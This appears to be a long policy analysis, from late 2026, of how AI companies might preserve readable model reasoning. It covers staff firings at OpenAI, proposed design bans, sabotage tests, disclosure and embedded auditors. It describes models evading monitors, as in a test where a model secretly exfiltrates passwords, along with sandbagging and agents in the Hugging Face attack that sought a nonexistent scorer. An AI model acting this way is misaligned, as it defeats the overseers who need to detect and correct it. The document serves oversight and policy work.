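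Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property.

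Within weeks of The Information's 1 September story about Astra's design, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

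The researchers say OpenAI gave them different explanations, none in writing. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal harder to understand.

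All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said OpenAI had not fired the three for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The spokeswoman later said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what else it found.

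In their letter of 8 October, the researchers asked for less than they had in their August proposal. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they addressed it to board members and several of the company's safety bodies. According to thezvi, the letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its leading models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. The researchers also asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

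An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, and OpenAI's public statement accepted that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He is a frequent critic of OpenAI, but his point is fair, because the company gave up nothing by agreeing.

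The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't publish for legal or personal reasons. The researchers' version is more detailed, but it relies on what people told them and on their own inference about the motive. Both accounts could be partly true. Soon after a leak, a company might enforce its rules strictly, and most strictly against people whose campaigning had become inconvenient. It is also unclear who gave The Information its story and whether anyone at OpenAI took over the work on an agreement between companies.

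The dispute exposed a difficulty with any such agreement. Balesni's proposal would have restricted the designs of models, which companies guard as closely as any other secret. Someone who negotiates such limits with outsiders will keep coming close to information the company wants to protect. Without clear rules on what staff may discuss, cautious employees will avoid the subject. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, though only he has reported this.

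### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Six weeks after the dismissals became public, Pachocki made a broader proposal. He called on developers to commit to common limits on their models, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Altman endorsed the idea.

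Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next at position i, and N is the number of tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A lower perplexity means a better model. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. Developers would have to agree on the test text and on how to adjust for differences in how their models split text into tokens.

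A floor on perplexity fits Pachocki's explanation of why monitoring is getting harder. If better initial training lets models do more without written steps, the floor would restrict that training directly, which a ban on scoring the reasoning can't do. It would also restrict much else that developers want from a stronger model, so they would give up far more by agreeing to it than by agreeing to the ban. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

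No common commitment on reasoning is known to have followed. In early December, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the controls as meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and doesn't mention how companies train or preserve reasoning.

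| Commitment | Date | Wording | Known departure | Who disclosed it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no direct training pressure on reasoning | Called "ongoing" in March 2026 | "not applying optimization pressure directly" to frontier models' reasoning | Accident: a grader with access to the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.4 Instant also affected | OpenAI, May 2026 | Apparently kept for Astra, but its reasoning is much less useful to monitors |
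| OpenAI: publish controllability and monitorability scores | March 2026 | In system cards "starting with GPT‑5.4 Thinking" | None known | Does not apply | Kept for Astra, whose scores showed the decline |
| OpenAI: automated graders should not see reasoning | 28 September 2026 | One of several "initial guidelines" | None known | Does not apply | Covers reinforcement learning only; OpenAI expects the guidelines to change |
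| Frontier Model Forum: four industry norms | 27 January 2026 | "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" | None that anyone could clearly establish | Does not apply | Recommendations that other considerations may override |
| Anthropic: no public pledge established | Does not apply | Does not apply | Accident: reasoning exposed in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, according to Redwood Research | Effect on monitorability unclear |
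| DeepSeek: no public pledge established | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deliberate safety and language rewards on R1's reasoning, with no known promise against them | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Policy for newer models unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI: no public pledge established | Does not apply | Does not apply | None known | Does not apply | Position unclear |
| OpenAI: support for an industry-wide commitment | 9 October 2026 | Monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" | None known | Does not apply | Pachocki has proposed common limits; no agreement known |

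## Ways to make the practices last: disclosure, outside checks and law

By early December 2026, AI companies had apparently reached no joint agreement about their models' reasoning, though people inside and outside the companies had proposed several. Some proposals would forbid certain training methods or model designs. Others would not restrict methods but would make a model pass a test. Still others would only have companies publish how well monitors can read a model's reasoning.

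| Design | What it binds | Who could verify it | Secrets it exposes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training against reasoning | What graders may read and reward | Someone with access to training code and records | Reward design and training data | Accidents, or pressure that spreads from graded answers |
| Ban on designs that hide reasoning | Architecture | Someone who knows the design, or can question staff who do | Architecture | Disputes over the limit, or models that need fewer written steps without a new design |
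| Test before internal use | Which models a company's own staff may use | Someone who can rerun the test | Monitoring methods and unreleased models | The company softens the test after paying for the model |
| Disclosure | What a company publishes | A third party that sees unredacted results | Some architecture and research plans | The scores get worse and the company carries on |

### Bans on methods

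Greenblatt's draft of summer 2026 and the one that Balesni and others wrote at OpenAI would both rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning. A company chooses its design before paying for the main training run, so such a ban takes effect while changing course is still fairly cheap. Redwood Research makes the same point about research prototypes, which cost a company much less to drop than a finished model.

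Every model does some computation between written tokens, so the ban needs to specify how much is allowed. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary model with more layers, so a limit strict enough to exclude every looped model would also forbid some conventional designs. A looser limit might permit Astra, if Pachocki is right that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A commenter in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests focusing a ban on designs whose hidden computation can continue without a fixed limit. The commenter gives perhaps a 25% chance that these become a problem, but thinks they could quickly become a much more dangerous one. A ban on these designs could also be clear because they have a precise mathematical definition, unlike reasoning that gradually becomes unreadable during ordinary training.

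A ban on training against reasoning is easier to check than a ban on certain model designs, at least for someone inside the company. OpenAI ran a detection tool over past training and found that it had accidentally shown reasoning to some graders. An outside auditor could use a similar tool to see which graders had received the reasoning, without judging the company's intent. But the auditor would need training records that developers guard closely, and the tool would miss cases where grading the answers indirectly shaped the reasoning.

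Neither ban would have prevented Astra's decline if growing capability caused most of it.

### Hubinger's test before internal use

Hubinger's proposal for dealing with that problem applies regardless of the cause. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The agreement covers internal use because a model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer has many chances to do damage before any customer uses it.

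In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Hubinger starts from the risk reports in which companies argue that their models are safe enough to use. He writes that the most important argument in these reports is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed. This argument depends heavily on models having to discuss the details in their reasoning. He thinks training against reasoning and hiding it inside the network are bad almost entirely because they would make sabotage easier to hide. People who disagree often claim that scoring the reasoning would make models explain themselves more fully, or that tools for reading a network's internal activity will replace readable text. Hubinger answers that if they are right, their models should pass the test.

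The test gives a model an ordinary task and a secret second one. For example, the model might have to repair a function that calculates medians while adding code that copies the company's passwords to an outside server. A monitor about as capable as the model watches it with the tools the company uses in practice. The testers push the model to succeed because they want to know whether it could fool the monitor, regardless of whether it would choose to. If it can, the company has to improve the monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to read.

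Hubinger admits that the trickiest part is probably deciding how hard the testers should push. For now, he would train the model directly to complete the sabotage without alerting the monitor, and he expects it would still fail at this. He thinks that approach would later be too severe, and that testers should then apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model could realistically have met in its normal training. If a company puts some pressure on reasoning, the test would include a similar amount. That amount is open to dispute, since a model might pass the test after 100 steps of sabotage training and fail it after 10,000.

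Much would also depend on the choice of tasks. Judging by OpenAI's results, Astra might have passed a test based on sabotaging the company's systems, but probably not one based on secretly underperforming. An AI company that uses models for safety research has good reason to count deliberate underperformance as sabotage, but it would also have a strong commercial reason not to.

A long reply in the same discussion makes this its main objection. Staff would be arguing about the test after colleagues had spent months on a model that the company badly wanted to use. Going back to an earlier design and retraining would be extremely expensive, so the author expects half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" the reasoning. The argument would start again with each new model, and the company's incentives would always favour release.

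The reply's second objection is that the tests cover only behaviour someone has thought to look for. Raw reasoning can reveal things nobody thought to test for. METR learned from it, for example, that many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for a scorer that didn't exist. A model could pass every sabotage test even if its reasoning no longer showed investigators such things.

A response in the discussion argues that a company will drop a new design more readily once it has evidence of harm. The long reply agrees that evidence would help, but argues that it would probably not arrive in time. A new design might barely improve the first model's ability to think without writing, yet make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next. Suppose the first model under either design can do, without writing, work that takes a person 4 minutes. If that figure grows by half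 each generation under the old design and doubles under the new one, the next models reach 6 and 8 minutes, which a noisy test might not separate. Two generations later, the figures are 13.5 and 32 minutes, but by then the company may have rebuilt its training around the new design.

That is a convincing reason not to rely on the test alone, though it doesn't show that a ban on designs would be enough. The reply tentatively prefers Hubinger's proposal to no commitment, and suggests combining it with a limit on architecture. The limit would stop a sudden jump in hidden computation, and the test could catch a slower loss from better training.

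Companies may also have more time for such tests than before. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting staff use newly trained frontier models for research. A company could run sabotage tests in that period, but two weeks may be too short if testers must first train the model to evade its monitor.

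### What companies could disclose

Disclosure restricts a company less, because the company can still build what it likes. Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal has three parts. The first is regular, independently verified reports of opaque serial depth. These would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that no customer has used. If the reports left out prototypes, a company could spend a year developing an opaque design before anyone outside knew.

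The verifier wouldn't have to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees could also tell the verifier in confidence when the company's figures were false. The company would publish its method of calculation and apply it to open-weight models too, so that it could report each depth as a multiple of the depth of a model anyone can inspect. It might tell the public, for example, that its most heavily used models are 0.9 to 1.4 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B and that one prototype is 40 times as deep, without revealing how the prototype works.

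Rivals would learn that too, and a company that suddenly reported a large increase would signal to them that its approach was worth copying. Redwood accepts that its plan gives away some intellectual property but considers the public interest more important. A company could reveal less by publishing a range, but this would hide the first small steps towards a deeper design.

Depth also misses some ways for agents to communicate without readable text. For example, a company might let one agent read part of another's stored internal state, which could pass a lot of information between them while barely increasing the depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to describe such arrangements separately. It also suggests measuring how well models do without written reasoning and comparing this with their overall ability. That comparison would probably have flagged Astra whether or not its design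 had changed, because the model could solve much longer maths problems than Sol without writing anything.

In the second part of the plan, companies would share their evidence about monitorability, ideally every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public. The third part is a published policy stating which designs the company considers dangerous to monitorability, what evidence would change its mind about a design, and how it weighs readable reasoning against performance. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to such designs.

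*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, proposes a shorter list of four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the reasoning, while detection and uplift describe how well monitoring works. The paper also recommends that developers give third parties access to the reasoning.

Detection and uplift can be poor even when the reasoning is readable. Uplift, if defined as the gain from letting a monitor read the reasoning as well as the actions, was negative in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor. Publishing only a readability score would not have revealed this.

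The paper audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose. None of the three had reported all four indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them. Reporting all four therefore seems feasible, although a measure that suits one company's models may need adapting before others can use it. Comparing companies would also require common tests and a common monitor.

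No one is obliged to act on a bad score, and OpenAI released Astra even though the decline was public. Disclosure did give critics and rivals a public record to respond to, rather than rumour. It also shortens the time a company can gain from a hidden change, which makes restraint easier to sustain in the repeated game described earlier. Both benefits depend on the reports being true, and a company whose models' reasoning is no longer readable has an obvious reason to choose tests that make them look better.

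### Assessors inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a promise by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave and how companies evaluate them; and Goodfire, which develops tools for reading a network's internal activity. Anthropic had opened its offices to METR in October.

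| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind this would be detectable | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning and rewards where available, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
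| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider study of monitors is not yet settled | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, with redactions and no results about internal-only models |
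| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs through the network's internal activity | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Its own assessments without prior approval, with limited redactions |

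The four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) include whether training rewards subversion and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team will get results from reinforcement learning, along with the available reasoning and rewards. The team could then look for cases where two attempts did the same thing but the one with more candid reasoning scored lower. That would be a sign of pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI has promised to avoid.

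However, Apollo may use only material covered by the agreed models, periods and claims, and OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might discover a grader that can read the reasoning, but only by chance while looking for something else.

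The rules about staff make such discoveries less likely. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply if, for example, an engineer mentioned to an Apollo researcher that for a week in October a grader could read the reasoning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is a real protection, but the public might learn only that Apollo had asked about something and received no answer.

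Critics focused on how far this fell short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She added that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak was hardly neutral, since he had lost his job in a dispute over contact with outsiders, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

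OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and plans a longer study in early 2027. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) still objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and choose which employees they meet. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

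By December, one of the assessors, Apollo, was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

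Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company's largest run is still one part of one model's training. Apollo could learn a great deal from it about whether that run rewarded hidden misbehaviour, but very little about whether other models had misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If Apollo publishes that result with its reasons, the pilot will at least have shown how much access a useful check requires.

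Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what both companies promised. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it gives the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removes and publicly dispute the removal. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level still need permission to publish.

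The arrangement has an important exception for model architectures. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees not to share them with METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high. METR may therefore be well placed to find out whether graders can see Claude's reasoning, but not whether a new version of Claude does more of its thinking inside the network. Redwood's interviews wouldn't solve this unless Anthropic exempted the figures needed to report depth. A single number for each model would expose much less than a design document.

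Redactions can also leave the public with conclusions it can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Evidence about a new architecture would be sensitive for the same reason. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much of the argument they must take on trust.

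Outside checks also need someone to act on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such checks may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. None of OpenAI's four pilots is known to give the assessor a vote on whether the company trains or releases a model.

### What law could add

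A law could supply the consequence that disclosure and outside checks lack. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements as possible ways to coordinate. It ties the choice to the "monitorability tax", which here means the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society.

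If readable reasoning took only 2% more computing power, published scores and some peer pressure might be enough to sustain it. At 50%, a company that kept its promise could lose its customers to one that didn't, and every developer would want to know that its rivals faced the same rule. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the extra computing power leading models would need. The savings researchers report for looped models suggest it may be large, but the need for extra checks, as with OpenAI's Astra, would reduce any saving.

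Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps that make sense however much developers must give up to keep models' reasoning monitorable. Governments would set up the means of verification before they need them, developers would refine and publish their monitorability tests, and outside researchers would work on monitoring new kinds of models in case the current kinds disappear. Verification is the most urgent for any future law, because a regulator can't enforce a rule against training on models' reasoning unless it can tell whether a company has done so.

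Existing rules don't settle whether developers must leave reasoning untrained and visible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure that a company might use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines if they don't follow it, but it has no rules on how to train or preserve reasoning.

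SB 53 could still give a voluntary promise legal force. If a company wrote into its framework that graders must never see the reasoning, it could be fined for breaking that rule. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A legislature could instead require every framework to include a rule on reasoning and a method for checking it.

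Courts may also influence what companies do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such cases could help settle whether liability makes developers more or less likely to keep reasoning readable.

Pachocki's common limits would need law or a very firm agreement to hold, because companies would have to hold back the training that makes models better. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to pace development. That is a step towards making the limits measurable, and a regulator could use such figures to set a threshold. But two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how much they reveal when they reason,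 so a limit on perplexity would have to accompany tests of monitorability.

Competition law is an obstacle to voluntary agreements between companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed never to use looped models, customers might pay more, and a competition authority could treat the deal as three rivals agreeing not to offer a cheaper product. A safety motive wouldn't automatically protect them. The risk is lower if each company adopts and publishes its own policy, as Redwood suggests, though companies could create a new problem by swapping unpublished design plans to check on each other. A statute would avoid most of the difficulty because the companies would be obeying a rule they hadn't negotiated among themselves.

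An agreement among American companies would not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or a new developer that stayed out. The more the members gave up by complying, the more an outsider could gain by using the forbidden design. A national law could cover foreign companies that sell in that country, but not models that people download and run elsewhere. A rule that made companies give up a lot would therefore eventually need an international agreement.

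Open-weight models make one part of such an agreement easier to verify. Anyone can calculate an upper bound on a model's depth from its published design, as Google DeepMind's researchers did for Gemma, and can test how readable its reasoning is. It is much harder to tell from the finished weights how the developer trained that reasoning. To check that, an inspector would need from DeepSeek the kind of training records that American developers hesitate to show their own assessors.
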